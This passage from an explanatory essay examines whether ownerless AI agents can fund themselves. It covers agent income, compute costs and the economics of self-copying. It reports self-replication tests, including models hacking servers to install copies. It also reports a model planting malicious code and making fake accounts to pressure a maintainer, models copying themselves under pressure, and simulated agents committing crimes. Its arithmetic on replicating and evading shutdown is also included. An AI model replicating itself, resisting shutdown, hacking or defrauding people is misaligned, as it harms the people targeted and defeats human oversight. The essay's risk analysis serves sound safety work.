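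The agent did reasonably well at contests and paid tasks. It entered 50, had no entry rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people. But it never sold a service of its own. By the developer's count, the median x402 listing earned two cents a month. This evidence comes from only one agent, and the developer wanted $8,000 to continue the study, but anyone can check the wallet's balance.

*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the agent-written blog samiopenlife, gives a similar account. The agent had a budget of $30 a day and completed one paid job in 79 days. One publishing site banned its account, another suspended it, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. Yet Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim from social media that an agent called Sami, one of six that each received $600, had survived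 by finding work. If this is the same agent, as the name suggests, the $600 would have lasted only 20 days, and somebody must have supplied roughly another $1,700 by day 79.

Conway's own customers provide no better evidence. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* describes an agent with $7.61 left after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The agent had started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped. The article lists ways to make money but includes no income figures.

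The largest experiment is iLands, a platform where people set up agents that must pay for their own activity. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents offering journalists and academics services they didn't want. One professor received about 40 emails in a week. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, said that neither iLands nor any person had directed the emails. iLands then added an unsubscribe link, which an agent with no company behind it might never have done.

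According to Tang's statement, reproduced by the journalist Ernie Smith (2026), only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out of money. That may not mean the agents were supporting themselves, because the average agent spent about 23 cents a day and began with $3 to $10 of credit, enough for 13 to 43 days without earning anything. The company also said it was covering much of the cost itself.

Some iLands agents may nevertheless earn enough to cover what the platform charges them. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes buying an article from one. The $8 would cover the agent's stated running costs for between a few days and a few weeks. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* describes another agent that licensed two songs for $100, which would cover more than a year at the average rate. But these prices include a subsidy, and buyers may lose interest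 once agents are no longer a novelty.

The best counterexample is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC report that it became a "crypto millionaire", but they also point out that most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically novelty cryptocurrencies. Truth Terminal shows that an agent can get rich, but other agents can't reliably copy a speculative windfall. There is still no good evidence that an ownerless agent has covered its full, unsubsidised costs through regular work.

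### What an hour costs and what a copy adds

Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when its expected income over some period is at least equal to its operating costs:

income ≥ model answers + other software + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

The table estimates only the cost of running a model. The first row uses an hourly figure that Qu and colleagues take from the company MiniMax. The other two assume $2 per processor-hour, the illustrative price used earlier for training runs. An A100 is older than an H100, so it may cost less.

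| Model and hardware | Per hour | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, at its developer's stated cost | $1 | $24 | $720 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 | $2 | $48 | $1,440 |
| Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s | $4 | $96 | $2,880 |

These are large sums compared with what agents' customers spend. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* valued a month of calls to 96,056 services at $74,931 in early December 2026, or 78 cents per service, assuming every caller paid the list price. If self-funding agents earned all of that money and had no other costs, it could support 104 agents at $1 an hour, or 26 that each rented two H100s.

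Reselling computation would be a hard way to earn this money. An agent that kept 10% of each sale would need $7,200 in monthly sales, almost a tenth of that market, to cover a $720 bill. It could find customers elsewhere, but it would compete with human resellers who already sell Claude for a fraction of the official price.

An agent that loses money will run out sooner if it copies itself. For example, an agent that has $1,000, spends $24 a day and earns $1 a day can run for about 43 days. If it divides the money equally among ten copies, each with the same daily costs and income, they will all stop after about four days.

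A profitable agent can grow by copying itself, as long as the copies don't compete for the same few jobs. If it earns $30 a day, spends $24, and needs $60 to start a copy, it can afford a new one every ten days. A provider that shut each copy down within a week would stop this growth, even if it detected none of them on the first day. If each new account also needed a $30 rented identity, the agent would have to survive for 15 days to pay for a copy.

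Copies could share a server to save money, since one server can answer requests from many agents. But then the provider could stop them all by switching off that server. Copies on separate machines are harder to stop but cost more to run.

### What models can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute developed RepliBench to test skills that an AI system would need to spread on its own. The tasks include passing an identity check at a financial service and buying computation from a cloud company. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

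The models did best at obtaining money and computation, and had more trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. The tasks were simplified and took place in controlled environments, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could fool a real bank. The institute judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told each model to break into a test server and install a working AI system there, which tested the complete sequence rather than separate skills. The open models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed an open Qwen model because they don't have access to their own weights.

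| Model | Runs that produced a working copy, excluding refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 33% |

Refusals greatly affect some of these results. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs.

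In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had supplied all four machines and made three of them easy to break into, each with a single known type of weakness and no further defences. The results show that a model can complete the whole process, but not how often it would succeed against a properly protected company.

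An agent that can pay for a server wouldn't need to break into one. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an older open model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the destination machine. This setup is closer to renting a server, though the researchers provided the machine and no provider was trying to stop the agent.

The UK institute also saw a model create accounts outside a simulation. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Opening such accounts is much easier than passing a document check or renting processors in a false name.

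Even a model that can replicate itself may not try to. The institute's trends report found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. An agent instructed to stay in business might face similar pressure.

### How serious is the risk?

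Lack of income is the strongest limit today, but it may weaken. Agents can do much more paid work than they could a year ago. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The case of the Polish developer's agent suggests that finding buyers is now a bigger problem than doing the work. A single windfall could also replace a steady income, since $1 million would pay to run an agent for 114 years at $1 an hour.

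An agent could also get around the limit through crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for making money could drift into fraud, even if its creator never intended this. The company Emergence AI simulated similar pressure in five towns of ten agents each, where agents had to earn computing credits to keep running. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), all ten Claude agents survived 15 days without committing a crime. All ten Gemini agents also survived, but committed 683 crimes. The GPT agents committed only two, but ran out of credits within a week because they discussed cooperation instead of earning credits. In a town that mixed different models, Claude agents began stealing and intimidating others.

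Each set of models had only one small town, so these results can't show how often any model would behave this way. But they give some reason to test agents together and under financial pressure, since Claude's good behaviour in its own town didn't carry over to the mixed one.

Providers can shut down an agent without knowing who owns it. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread across several providers and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer without eliminating them. That is probably right for a profitable agent that runs an open-weight model, because no model provider could cut off its access to the model. But a few shutdowns could permanently stop an agent that can barely afford one server.

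Secure hardware would make some kinds of intervention harder. EigenCloud's *Sovra* describes an agent whose host can't read its secrets and which can restart elsewhere from an encrypted backup. EigenCloud also claims that the agent earns money and pays for its own computation. The host could still cut the power, but it couldn't take the keys to the agent's accounts or easily inspect what the agent had been doing. Investigators would have to find the backup or the next host, or persuade a court to freeze the agent's stablecoins.

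An agent's dependence on other services is a more reliable limit for now. Agents need customers, publishing sites, payment services and usually somebody else's model. The agent behind samiopenlife lost two of its accounts within about 40 days. A criminal agent might avoid many of these services by using stolen processors. Ordinary computer security would then matter more than rules for sellers.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Conway's project because it lengthens the "feedback loop between humans and AI". The software developer Nader Dabit defended it as the kind of odd experiment that has often moved cryptocurrency forward. Buterin's concern is strongest when the owner has gone, because the agent could change its methods without anyone noticing. A few profitable agents could then do lasting damage, as a few early computer viruses did.

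Legal threats won't deter an owner who is dead or can't be found. Qu and colleagues consider giving these agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They recognise that creators could use this status to escape blame, and prefer to allow the agent's money to be seized while keeping liability for people who materially help to deploy it or benefit from its deployment. A deposit would suit this approach because a marketplace can keep the money without finding the owner. Companies such as Conway could also become liable if they rent computation to agents without recording a responsible person, which would give them a reason to identify the creator before the first sale.
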